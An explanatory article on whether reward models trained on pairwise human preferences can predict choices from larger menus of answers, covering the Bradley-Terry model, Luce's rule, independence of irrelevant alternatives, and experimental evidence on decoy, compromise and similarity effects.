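# Menu-dependent preferences: can reward models trained on pairs predict which of many answers people prefer?

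## What is a menu-dependent preference, and why does it matter for reward models?

A menu-dependent preference is a preference between two options that changes with the other options available. Choice theorists call the full set of options the menu, or choice set. The idea comes from economics and psychology, and it matters for the reward models that companies use to build chatbots. A reward model gives a numerical score to an answer to a prompt. Developers train it on records of people choosing between two answers, then use its scores to pick the best of many answers. This assumes that people's preference between two answers stays the same when other answers are added.

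*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) includes the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" A short answer just says no. A longer one also says no, and adds who Oppenheimer was and what he did in the Manhattan Project. Suppose that 100 people see these two answers and 50 choose each (all vote counts here are invented). Now a third answer is added, a padded version of the long one that makes every point twice and gets a date wrong. It makes the long answer look better by comparison, and the votes become 40 for the short answer, 57 for the long one and 3 for the padded one. This pattern is familiar from experiments on consumer choice, and psychologists call it the attraction effect. A reward model fitted to the first vote gives the short and long answers equal scores, so it cannot reproduce the 40 to 57 split.

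Such a shift need not be a mistake. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) argued that preferences may depend on the process of choosing, and treated this as a subject for the theory of maximizing behaviour. A third answer can also inform the reader. If it mentions that physicists nominated Oppenheimer for the prize, a reader may reasonably mark down the short answer for leaving that out.

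### Training on pairs, selecting from many

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure for fitting a chatbot to human judgement. Developers first train the language model on answers written by experts. They then train a reward model on human preferences, and finally use reinforcement learning to push the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The last two steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

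Preference data mostly come in pairs. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one, sometimes on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". According to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, almost everyone then reduces these grades to which answer the annotator chose and which they rejected.

To get from these records to scores, developers need a rule connecting the two. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is then

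$$P(a \succ b \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)}+e^{r(x,b)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Put another way, the log-odds of $a$ beating $b$ equal the difference of their scores. Only the difference counts, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. A gap of zero means an even split, and a gap of about 0.41 means 60:40.

Training looks for scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the same course, derives the loss for a single pair, with $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one:

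$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 points, and 2.13 when it trails by 2 points. Training makes small adjustments to the network's weights over many thousands of pairs, which raise the scores of answers like the chosen ones and lower the scores of answers like the rejected ones. The network is usually a language model with one extra layer on top, which turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number.

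The score $r(x,y)$ depends only on the prompt $x$ and one answer $y$. During training, the loss compares the scores of two answers. After training, the network scores each answer separately, so an answer gets the same score no matter how many other answers are available.

This makes the scores convenient for selection. In best-of-n sampling, a language model generates $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. Reranking does the same with existing answers, which may come from several models. In rejection sampling, developers train the chatbot on the top-scoring answers. Lambert suggests generating 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, so a reward model trained on menus of two routinely ranks menus ten times as large.

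### Luce's rule

Bradley-Terry covers pairs and is silent about menus of three. The usual extension is Luce's rule, after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who derived it in 1959. An option's chance of being the choice from a menu $A$ is its exponentiated score divided by the sum over the menu:

$$P(i \mid A)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j\in A}e^{r_j}}.$$

Economists call the same formula the multinomial logit. One derivation starts from a random-utility model, in which each option's value has a random part and the chooser takes the option with the highest value. Let the value of answer $i$ be $U_i=r_i+\varepsilon_i$. The random part $\varepsilon_i$ may represent one person's passing moods or differences in taste between people. Assume the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent and each follows the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve with cumulative distribution $F(z)=\exp(-e^{-z})$ and density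 $f(z)=e^{-z}\exp(-e^{-z})$.

The proof, which the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) sets out, begins by holding the noise on answer $i$ at some value $z$. Answer $i$ then wins if the noise on every rival $j$ falls below $r_i-r_j+z$. Because the noise terms are independent, the probabilities of these events multiply, and averaging over $z$ gives

$$P(i \mid A)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}f(z)\prod_{j\neq i}F(r_i-r_j+z)\,dz.$$

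Putting in the Gumbel formula turns the product into $\exp\big(-e^{-z}\sum_{j\neq i}e^{r_j-r_i}\big)$. The density $f(z)$ contributes one more factor of $\exp(-e^{-z})$, which is exactly the missing term for $j=i$. Now write $S=\sum_{j\in A}e^{r_j-r_i}$ for the completed sum and substitute $t=e^{-z}$:

$$P(i \mid A)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}e^{-z}\exp(-S e^{-z})\,dz=\int_0^\infty e^{-St}\,dt=\frac{1}{S}.$$

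Multiplying the top and bottom of $1/S$ by $e^{r_i}$ gives Luce's rule. With two options on the menu it is Bradley-Terry.

The logit formula depends on the Gumbel assumption. Train (2003), in *Logit*, credits McFadden with showing the converse in 1974: if the logit formula holds, the unobserved part of utility must have this distribution. Normally distributed noise, the more obvious choice, does not give the formula, as *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) points out. The assumption that the noise is independent across answers matters at least as much. It implies that a person's extra liking for the long answer about Oppenheimer doesn't help predict the same person's liking for a reworded copy of it, which is hard to believe.

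Under the rule, a few pairwise win rates can determine all the others, as well as the shares on larger menus. Suppose that answer A beats B 60:40 and B beats C 60:40, so the odds are 1.5 to 1 in each case. If we set C's strength (its exponentiated score) at 1, then B's is 1.5 and A's is 2.25. A must therefore beat C by 2.25 to 1, or 69.2% of the time, although nobody has compared the two. On the three-way menu the strengths sum to 4.75, so A gets 2.25/4.75, or about 47%, while B gets 32% and C gets 21%. If a fourth answer D loses to C 40:60, its strength is 0.667, and we can calculate the four-way shares in the same way.

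| Menu | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 60.0% | 40.0% | | |
| B, C | | 60.0% | 40.0% | |
| A, C | 69.2% | | 30.8% | |
| A, B, C | 47.4% | 31.6% | 21.1% | |
| A, B, C, D | 41.5% | 27.7% | 18.5% | 12.3% |

A has one and a half times B's share in every row that contains both. Four answers form eleven menus of two or more, with 17 shares that could vary freely, but three score differences determine all of them. The answers also keep the same order by share on every menu. If Luce's rule holds and the scores are right, best-of-n sampling returns the answer that people would pick most often from the full set.

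The Plackett-Luce model extends Luce's rule to rankings. It treats a full ranking as a series of choices, in which a person picks the best answer by Luce's rule, then the best of the rest, and so on. The ranking A, B, C has probability 0.474 × 0.6, or about 28%. Some developers, including the makers of the Starling models, have trained reward models on whole rankings this way. With only two answers, the training loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

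Votes between pairs can test part of this. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested what they call the product rule, which predicts the odds between A and C from the odds between A and B and between B and C. They used data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two language models. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while the two models' records against shared opponents implied 60.3%. A single score per model is therefore slightly off for closely related models. That result concerns models averaged over many prompts, and Bakshi and colleagues extend it to reward models, which score single answers, only as a hypothesis. These votes can't test the larger claim, that the odds between two answers stay the same when a third is added, because no voter saw a third answer.

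### Independence of irrelevant alternatives, and regularity

That larger claim has a name. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is the condition that the odds between two options are the same on every menu that contains both. In the notation of Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2021), in *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit*, $p(a,A)$ is the probability of choosing $a$ from menu $A$. If $A$ and $B$ are any two menus that both contain $a$ and $b$, IIA requires

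$$\frac{p(a,A)}{p(b,A)}=\frac{p(a,B)}{p(b,B)}.$$

Luce proved that IIA and Luce's rule are equivalent if every option on every menu has some chance of being chosen.

The name IIA is ambiguous, because Kenneth Arrow's work on rational choice contains a condition with the same name. Arrow's condition involves no probabilities. It says that if a person would choose $a$ from a large menu, they should still choose $a$ after some of the other options are removed. Luce thought of his axiom as the natural probabilistic form of Arrow's. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2020) makes this precise by proving that choices obey Luce's axiom exactly when the options with a non-zero chance of being chosen are the best ones under some fixed preference, in Arrow's sense, and the odds among those best options stay consistent from menu to menu. From here on, IIA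 means Luce's condition on odds.

Regularity is a weaker condition. It requires only that adding an option never raises the chance that people choose an existing one:

$$p(x,A\cup\{y\})\le p(x,A).$$

*Do You Have My Size In Stock?* (2026), a paper on which products a shop should carry, notes that researchers commonly regard it as the weakest form of rational choice.

IIA implies regularity, and the proof takes one line if we use Luce's axiom in its original form. The chance of choosing $x$ from a large menu equals the chance that the choice falls within some smaller part of the menu, times the chance of choosing $x$ from that part alone. Let the smaller part be the old menu $A$ and the large menu be $A$ plus the newcomer $y$. Then

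$$p(x,A\cup\{y\})=p(x,A)\times p(A,A\cup\{y\}),$$

and since the last factor is a probability, it cannot exceed 1. The share of $x$ can fall or stay level. Any rise is therefore a violation of IIA as well as of regularity. In the Oppenheimer example, the padded answer took 3% of the votes, so IIA allowed the short and the long answer 48.5% each. The long answer got 57%, which is more than it had before.

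IIA can fail even when regularity holds. Suppose we return to the even split and replace the padded answer with a near-copy of the long one, with the same content in slightly different words. Half the people want brevity and half want detail, and those who want detail do not care which detailed answer they get. The short answer now gets 50% and each long one gets 25%. Adding the near-copy did not increase the share of either original answer, so regularity holds. But the odds of the short answer against the original long one have gone from 1:1 to 2:1, so IIA fails. Luce's rule would have given each answer a third.

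The example is a version of one that the economist Gérard Debreu published in 1960, usually retold with a red bus, a blue bus and a train. Xu and colleagues use the words "dog", "cat" and "feline" as guesses at someone's favourite pet, and argue that human preferences over text cannot satisfy IIA because almost any message has others that are virtually equivalent to it. Under Luce's rule, each additional copy makes the prediction worse. Heckman (2023) notes in *Conditional Logit Models* that each added bus colour lowers the predicted share of people who go by car. If there are nine versions of the long answer, all with the same score as the short one, the rule predicts that the short answer will get a tenth of the votes, even though half of the people still want it.

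In the near-copy case, nobody has changed their mind. IIA fails because the vote pools two kinds of people, so the failure doesn't prove that any individual has a menu-dependent preference.

Regularity is more useful on this point because, as Kovach and Tserenjigmid note, every random-utility model satisfies it. Someone who chooses $x$ from the larger menu values it above everything else there, so they would also choose it from the smaller menu. This holds however much people disagree, as long as the menu doesn't change how they value the answers. For instance, the lecture slides *Random Utility Models* list the mixed logit, which averages Luce's rule over people with different tastes, as a model that can violate IIA but satisfies regularity. Disagreement between people can therefore produce the 50-25-25 split but not the rise from 50 to 57. If the rise is real, the menu has changed how some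 people value the answers.

With a separate group of 100 people for each menu, a rise of 7 points is only about one standard error, so an experimenter would need far larger groups to rule out luck. A test of regularity can also miss real changes in people's valuations, because a menu can change them without pushing any option's share above its old level.

### Three menus

"Menu" can refer to three different sets of answers in the training and use of a reward model, and an argument about one may not apply to the others.

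An annotator's menu is the set of answers on the screen when the annotator chooses. For text it is usually a pair, though Arena also lets voters call a tie. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures at once and record which one the user picks. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, stresses that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternatives shown, and that every answer on the screen may be wrong. Developers sometimes ask annotators to compare several answers to a prompt and then split the result into pairs for training, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, an early chatbot model. These pairs look like any others in the dataset, but if the annotator saw all the answers together, an answer outside the pair may have influenced the preference recorded in it.

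A selector's menu is the set of candidates it scores before returning one. A standard reward model cannot show menu dependence, because it scores each answer alone. Some systems instead ask a language model to judge all the candidates together, so the other candidates can affect the verdict. In best-of-n sampling, the candidates are normally near-copies of one another, because they usually come from one language model answering one prompt. But best-of-n sampling needs only the top answer, so a menu effect matters only if it changes which answer comes first. An effect that moves the odds from 60:40 to 70:30 does not change the winner.

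A user's menu is the set of answers shown to the person who typed the prompt, and in best-of-n sampling it normally holds one answer. If a system trains on pairs, selects from sixteen answers and shows one, the shares that Luce's rule assigns to the menu of sixteen describe a choice that nobody makes. When such a system returns a disappointing answer, the annotators' preferences may have depended on the other answers on their screens, or the user may judge an answer alone differently from how annotators judge it beside another. The reward model may also have given a bad answer too high a score, which can happen even if every preference is independent of the menu.

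## How does adding an option change what people choose?

Researchers have studied this question since the 1970s, mostly by asking students to choose between products described by two numbers. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, used six-packs of beer, each with a price and a quality rating out of 100. Suppose beer A costs $1.80 and is rated 50, while beer B costs $2.60 and is rated 70. A is cheaper and B is better, so the choice depends on how much a person cares about quality. Adding a third beer close to B in price and quality can make people more or less likely to choose B, depending on the third beer's exact price and rating.

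| Third beer | Price | Quality | Place on the grid | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | $2.64 | 71 | Almost on top of B | B loses more than A (similarity effect) |
| Decoy | $3.00 | 70 | Level with B on quality, but dearer | B gains (attraction effect) |
| Extreme | $3.40 | 90 | As far beyond B as B is beyond A | B, now in the middle, gains on A (compromise effect) |

The decoy comes from the experiment, and the other two beers, A and B, are invented. B dominates the decoy, meaning it is better on one attribute and at least as good on the other. A does not, because the decoy has a higher quality rating than A. Psychologists call B the target and A the competitor. Under Luce's rule, adding a third beer would reduce the shares of A and B by the same proportion, whatever its attributes.

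### The founding experiments

In 1972, Amos Tversky gave the similarity effect its standard form. He hypothesized that a new option takes more than its proportional share from the options it resembles, and his experiments showed that adding a similar option could change the odds between the two original options. Like the near-copy of the Oppenheimer answer, this breaks IIA but not regularity. Huber and colleagues mention a 1963 study of gambles that found the same pattern. In 1977, Luce still described regularity as the one general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had contradicted.

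The attraction effect contradicts the rule that adding an option can't raise another option's share. Huber and colleagues had 153 business students choose between cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and televisions. Some students chose between two options, and others also saw a decoy meant to favor one of the two, the target. On average, the decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points, ranging from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for televisions. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. The target gained in 18 of 24 comparisons, but the results were uneven. One beer's share rose from 43% to 63% with one decoy and fell to 35% with another. Only 33 to 40 students saw each decoy, so any single comparison could be quite inaccurate.

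Ninety-three of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys. These students chose the target 53% of the time without a decoy and 56% with one, a much smaller difference. Huber and colleagues think many students repeated their earlier answers.

They also proposed a reason nobody had seen regularity fail before. Earlier experimenters had added options that people wanted. A popular new option takes share from all the others, which can hide a smaller change in how people compare the original two. Only about 2% of the students chose a decoy, so it took almost no share from the original options and the change became visible.

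Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, predicted the compromise effect, in which an option gains share when it becomes the middle one, even if nothing on the menu is plainly inferior. The main experiment had 372 students and used options that lay on a straight line on the grid. On average, an option's share of choices was 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle, and 9 of 11 comparisons were statistically significant. For instance, a $299 television got 23% of choices at one end of the range and 48% in the middle.

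In the clearest case, students chose between two calculator batteries while a third was listed but unavailable. One available battery lasted 12 hours with a 2% risk of corrosion, and the other lasted 14 hours with a 4% risk. When the unavailable battery lasted 10 hours with no risk, 66% of students chose the 12-hour battery. When it lasted 16 hours with a 6% risk, only 40% did, and the other 60% chose the 14-hour battery. Because nobody could choose the unavailable battery, the 26-point difference came entirely from a change in how students compared the other two.

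Those figures also make a neat test of regularity. Let $p$ be the share of option $X$ on a menu that favours $X$, and $q$ the share of its rival $Y$ on a menu that favours $Y$. Regularity says that neither share can exceed what the option would get if $X$ and $Y$ were alone on the menu. Those two shares add up to 1, so

$$p+q\le P(X\mid\{X,Y\})+P(Y\mid\{X,Y\})=1.$$

For the batteries, the sum is 0.66 + 0.60 = 1.26. If listing an unavailable battery counts as adding an option, at least one addition must have raised the share of a battery already on the menu. The test needs no data on the two-option menu. If the experimenter assigns people to menus at random, differences in taste cannot explain a failure.

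Simonson also repeated the attraction experiment, with similar results. When a $1.90 beer had a single rival, 31% of students chose it. Its share rose to 43% with a decoy that it dominated, and fell to 19% when its rival dominated the decoy. Simonson then fitted a logit model that accounted for how much each student said the attributes mattered. Dominating a decoy added 1.17 to an option's log-odds and being in the middle added 0.63, which multiply its odds by about 3.2 and 1.9. A standard reward model can't represent these effects, because they depend on the rest of the menu.

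### Why would an inferior option help?

Simonson's explanation is that undecided people look for a reason to choose, and the decoy provides one. They may not know whether B is better than A, but they can see that B is better than the decoy. According to *Context Effects without Context* (2005), a consumer who is unsure which of two attributes matters more may find a middle option easiest to justify because it combines both.

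To test this, Simonson told some students that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask for a justification, and promised others confidentiality. The decoy's position changed the target's share by about 17 points more among students who expected to be evaluated. For the compromise effect, the difference was only 2.6 points and not significant, although a pilot study with 147 students had found a difference. Another 100 students predicted how a class would react to particular choices. They expected less criticism for choosing either a dominating option or a middle option, but thought only the dominating option would be easier to justify.

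Simonson also asked students to think aloud. One student, choosing among three supermarkets, had rated distance as far more important than variety, so the nearest shop was the obvious choice. Then the student noticed that one of the two more distant shops was closer than the other and had more variety, and switched to the better of those two.

But a wish to justify one's choice can't be the whole explanation. The attraction effect remained when Simonson promised confidentiality. *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also cites studies that found it in hummingbirds, honeybees and slime moulds, and slime moulds don't justify their choices to anyone. It is also unclear whether careful thought strengthens the effect. Simonson's students spoke for longer before choosing a dominating option, unless they had begun by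 saying that one attribute mattered more. But *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments* (Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino, 2024) cites work in which people who rely on intuition show a larger effect than people who deliberate.

Another explanation is that the decoy changes how much weight people give each attribute. Suppose the target is now A, the cheap beer. A decoy at $1.80 with a rating of 40 widens the range of quality on the menu from 20 points to 30, which might make B's 20-point lead look smaller. A decoy with a rating of 30 widens the range to 40 points, so it should work better. Huber and colleagues tried both kinds of decoy across their products, and each added 13 points to the target's share. They also tried to draw attention to price by adding a decoy priced between the two original options, such as a beer at $2.20 with a rating of 50. Decoys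 of that kind added only 4 points. The decoy's position matters, but the results don't fit the simple idea that a wider range makes a fixed difference look smaller.

A third possibility is that people compare options two at a time, and some pairs are easier to compare than others. In *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025), Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava explain the idea as a count of wins. In the first menu, with B as the target, B easily beats the decoy. A is hard to compare with either the decoy or B, because in each pair one option is cheaper and the other is better, so neither wins. B ends up with one win and A with none. If A also beat the decoy easily, A and B would each have one win and the decoy would make no difference.

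This would explain a puzzling result from experiments where people pick the largest of three rectangles. Decoys had helped the target when the rectangles were in a row and hurt it when they were in a triangle. Suppose the target and the competitor each have an area of 50 and the decoy has an area of 40. Anyone judging area can see that the decoy is smaller than both, even though it may be wider than the competitor. Rath and colleagues compared rectangles with star-like shapes, whose sizes are harder to judge. When people saw the shapes in pairs, they were more accurate at comparing the target with the decoy than at comparing the competitor with the decoy, by 18 percentage points for stars and 8.5 for rectangles. With three shapes in a triangle, stars produced an attraction effect, while rectangles produced no effect on average.

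A 2025 manuscript, *Pair-wise Comparison Difficulty Mediates the Attraction Effect*, reports that people find two rectangles easier to compare when they are side by side than when they are placed diagonally. When 38 volunteers chose among three rectangles arranged in a triangle, their choices depended on which pair formed the horizontal base. Excluding choices of the decoy, they chose the target 56% of the time when it shared the base with the decoy, and 44.5% of the time when the competitor shared the base with the decoy. Moving the same shapes around a screen seems unlikely to change which one is easier to justify, or how much height matters relative to width. Unlike a preference between two beers, these tasks have a right answer, so the finding may not fully apply to preferences.

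### The replication dispute

By 2014 the attraction effect was one of the best-known findings in consumer research. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) argued that it depended on presenting products artificially. People buying a television look at the screens in the shop rather than comparing picture-quality ratings of 7.3 and 8.8. The researchers knew of only five studies that had found the effect with less stylised options. Their objection matters for reward models because annotators compare passages of text, not pairs of numbers.

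In their own experiments, they found the effect in four of five cases where numbers represented the attributes. With pictures, verbal descriptions or direct experience, such as tasting a drink, they found it only twice, and in some experiments the decoy reduced the target's share. One choice was between photographs of an apple and an orange, with a mouldy apple or a bruised orange as the decoy.

According to Kato and colleagues, Yang and Lynn ran a larger set of tests, also reported in 2014, and found a significant attraction effect in 12% of 91 scenarios. The rate was 24% for the 37 scenarios with numbers only and 4% for the 54 with images or verbal descriptions. The 4% rate is close to what chance alone would produce. Even with numbers, about three quarters of scenarios showed no significant effect, which is evidence against the idea that the effect is easy to produce. However, a count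 of significant results can miss small effects.

Huber, Payne and Puto replied that many of the failed tests did not meet the conditions for the effect. According to Rath and colleagues, they named four problems: a strong existing preference between the two main options, difficulty in seeing that one option dominates another, wide differences in how people weigh the attributes, and strong feelings about the decoy. In a separate reply, Simonson suggested that a bad decoy might taint the option it resembles, as seeing a mouldy apple may put someone off all apples.

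These points are plausible, but defenders of the attraction effect can raise them after almost any failure to find it. Trendl, Stewart and Mullett therefore tried in 2021 to meet the conditions in advance. Their participants chose between films by title, and the decoys had no effect. They concluded that the attraction effect may be confined to stylised experiments. Rath and colleagues suggest that such failures may come from decoys that were not worse than the target while avoiding being worse than the other option. They tested this with shapes, not films, so the film result remains the best evidence against a general attraction effect.

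The strongest recent evidence in favour is a registered report by Hasan and colleagues, which means a journal accepted their plan before they collected the data. They recruited 2,293 Americans online and asked about six kinds of product, including laptops, paper towels and apartments. About 2,000 participants saw three options at a time. Across 24 conditions, the experimenters varied whether the attributes appeared as numbers or bar graphs, whether the options were in rows or columns, and the order of the target, competitor and decoy. People chose the target significantly more often than the competitor in 23 conditions, and the difference in the other condition was in the same direction but not significant. On average, they chose the target about 1.5 times as often.

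Each option was the target for some participants and the competitor for others, so the test of regularity from the battery experiment applies. At a ratio of 1.5 to 1, the target gets 60% of the choices that don't go to the decoy. Hasan and colleagues expected the decoy to take 5% to 10% of choices, as in earlier studies. Even at 10%, a typical target would get 54% of all choices, and the shares of two such targets would add up to 108%.

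The report addresses only part of the criticism, though. A bar graph still presents a laptop as two amounts, and none of the options were photographs, films or passages of text. The results also depended on the products. The highlighters and paper towels came from an earlier study that had found very large effects, and 20 of their 24 conditions were significant. The apartments, cars and laptops had new attribute values, and only 11 of their conditions were significant.

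Few experiments have involved real purchases. Simonson mentions two studies in which participants played one of their chosen gambles for money, and both found an attraction effect. Kato and colleagues ran what they believe is the first randomized field experiment, on pixivFANBOX, a Japanese service where fans pay creators a monthly subscription. They picked 8,578 creators who offered two plans and emailed a random 7,584 of them to suggest adding a third plan that cost more and offered nothing extra. Of the emailed creators, 4.4% added one, against 0.9% of the others. To estimate the effect of a decoy plan, the researchers compared the two groups and scaled up the difference, because so few creators had followed the suggestion.

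By that estimate, a decoy plan increased sales. The evidence is borderline for creators as a whole (p = 0.054) and stronger for the middle half by previous sales (p = 0.005), with no detectable effect on the smallest or largest sellers. The size of the effect is not credible. The paper reports a 5.7% gain for the middle half, but this comes from a coefficient of 5.75 on the logarithm of sales, which would mean that sales multiplied by more than 300.

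It is also unclear whether the attraction effect caused the increase. A decoy should move buyers from the cheaper plan to the target, which would raise the average payment, but the number of supporters rose and the average payment did not. Among new customers of the middle group, the average payment for the two original plans did rise (p = 0.049), but the estimated increase was nearly fourfold, which is again hard to believe. Ordinary sales data from the same service, where creators decided for themselves whether to add a decoy, fit the theory better. New buyers' odds of choosing the target plan were about 1.7 times as high when the creator offered a decoy. The difference was smaller for people who subscribed to several creators.

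### When the effects appear, vanish or reverse

Decoys work best on people who are close to undecided. In 36 of the 82 think-aloud choices that Simonson analysed for the attraction effect, people began by saying that one attribute mattered more, so they had little need for a decoy to break a tie. Attraction effects are more common when the target is the less popular of the two main options, and they can reverse when it is already the favourite. Explaining more fully what the numbers mean also weakens the effect but does not remove it.

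The type of attribute may explain much of the disagreement about images. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, distinguished attributes that people see as amounts, such as the size of a bottle, from attributes that differ only in kind, such as colour or typeface. In one test of amounts, about 1,500 people chose between photographs of a big and a small bottle of olive oil. The decoy was the same size as one of them, and so the same price, but only partly full. In tests of differences in kind, the decoys included a logo with uneven letter spacing and a sign with a misshapen arrow.

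| Target | Share without decoy | Share with decoy | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big bottle | 42.5% | 69.9% | +27.4 |
| Small bottle | 57.5% | 80.1% | +22.6 |
| Scarf fabric | 64.8% | 55.2% | −9.6 |
| Logo | 55.0% | 46.0% | −9.0 |
| Arrow sign | 40.3% | 31.5% | −8.8 |

The shares leave out the few people who chose the decoy. Brendl and colleagues also found attraction effects with seats on an auditorium plan and with printed photographs that differed in size and sharpness, so a picture can produce the effect if it shows an amount. The reversals also break regularity, because adding an option that almost nobody wants raised the competing logo's share from 45% to 54%. Brendl and colleagues suggest that people put the target and the decoy in one category and let the flaw in one count against the other, but they did not test this. All of these choices were hypothetical.

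Presentation seems to change the size of the effect more often than its direction. Hasan and colleagues found a stronger effect with numbers than with graphs, and a weaker one when the competitor stood between the target and the decoy. The effect was strongest when the decoy came first and the target second. Whether the layout used rows or columns made no difference on average, whereas in an earlier study the effect disappeared under one of the two layouts. In the bottle experiments, the effect persisted when the other bottle stood between the target and its decoy.

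Researchers have argued much less about the compromise effect. It is easiest to see when the extreme option is unavailable or very different from the others, because people may also choose a similar, attractive option over the one it puts in the middle. Simonson made the extra televisions very different from the others for this reason. According to work that Hasan and colleagues cite, attraction and compromise effects tend to occur together, and the similarity effect tends to be weak where they are strong.

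The similarity effect occurs only when the added option is one that people would actually choose, and people may disagree about whether it is. Brendl and colleagues designed one of their scarf fabrics as a decoy, an inferior version of the target fabric. When they asked 1,496 people to choose between the two, 577 preferred the decoy and another 100 could not decide, so the researchers excluded both groups from the main result. For those 577 people, the decoy was a serious rival to the target. If an experimenter pools everyone's choices, a similarity effect in one group can cancel an attraction effect in another, and the odds between the two original options may hardly change even though adding a third changed many people's choices.

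## Can pairwise comparisons reveal what a group will choose from a larger set?

In general, they can't. The decoy experiments suggest that a third option can change how people value the other two. But even if everyone had a fixed ranking of the answers and took the highest-ranked one on offer, pairwise votes wouldn't show which preferences occur together in the same person, and that affects what the group chooses from larger menus.

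### When every pair is a tie

In Xu and colleagues' pet example, suppose that half of a group has dogs in mind, half has cats, and nobody cares whether the word is "cat" or "feline". Any two of the words "dog", "cat" and "feline" then split the group 50:50, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score. As with Debreu's buses, Luce's rule predicts that each will get a third of the choices when all three are offered, but "dog" gets half, and "cat" and "feline" get a quarter each.

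We can't tell from the pairwise votes alone that Luce's rule is wrong here. In a group where all six possible rankings are equally common, every pair is a tie and each option gets a third of the choices, as the rule predicts. Other groups with the same ties choose differently again. For instance, X, Y and Z might be a short, a medium and a long answer. If half the group wants brevity, half wants detail, and the medium answer is everyone's second choice, nobody picks the medium answer from all three.

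| Group | Rankings | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y and Z are near-copies | XYZ, XZY, YZX and ZYX, 25% each | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| No pattern | All six rankings, equally common | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Y is everyone's second choice | XYZ and ZYX, 50% each | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The medium answer can even win both of its pairwise comparisons and be the least popular choice from three. Suppose 45% of people rank the short answer first, 45% rank the long answer first, and both groups still rank the medium answer second. The remaining 10% rank the medium answer first. It then beats each of the others 55% to 45%, but only 10% of people choose it from all three.

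Pairwise votes do set limits on what can happen. If everyone has a fixed ranking, an answer's share of a larger menu can't exceed its lowest pairwise win rate, because of regularity. There is also a lower limit. Anyone who doesn't choose $A$ from the full menu must prefer at least one of its rivals, so

$$1-\sum_{j\neq A}P(j\succ A)\;\le\;P(A\mid\text{menu})\;\le\;\min_{j\neq A}P(A\succ j).$$

An answer that beats each of two rivals 90% of the time must get between 80% and 90% of the choices when all three are offered. But the lower limit falls quickly as the menu grows. If an answer beats each of 15 rivals 90% of the time, its share of the choices from all 16 could be anywhere from 0% to 90%. A majority would be guaranteed only if it beat every rival more than 96.7% of the time.

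### Two groups with identical pairwise votes

The problem can arise without ties. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) give an example of two sets of rankings that have the same pairwise rates but different winners. They devised it for language models that receive conflicting instructions, but it works equally well with two groups of ten people.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
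|---|---|---|
| Rank A, B, C | 5 people | 2 people |
| Rank B, A, C | 2 people | 5 people |
| Rank C, B, A | 3 people | none |
| Rank C, A, B | none | 3 people |
| Prefer A to B | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer A to C | 70% | 70% |
| Prefer B to C | 70% | 70% |
| Choose A, B, C from all three | 50%, 20%, 30% | 20%, 50%, 30% |

Three people in each group like C best. In Group 1, their second choice is B, so when C is missing they vote for B and cancel out A's lead. In Group 2, their second choice is A, so they vote for A and cancel out B's lead. Votes between A and B don't distinguish people who like B best from people who like C best and B second.

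More pairwise votes would not help tell the groups apart, because both would still produce the same rates. A reward model trained on either group's votes gives A and B equal scores, so its choice between them is arbitrary. In Group 1, it might return the most popular of the three answers or the least popular.

Laddha and colleagues also calculated how much accuracy a forecaster must lose by seeing only pairs. They measured the loss as the average shortfall, in nats, in the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happens. The best forecast from pairs alone is 35% for A, 35% for B and 30% for C, which falls short by 0.066 nats in both groups. Luce's rule gives the three answers strengths in the ratio 7:7:3, so it predicts 41%, 41% and 18%, with a larger shortfall of 0.112 nats. The rule underestimates C because it equates a 30% pairwise win rate with general weakness, even though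 30% of people like C best.

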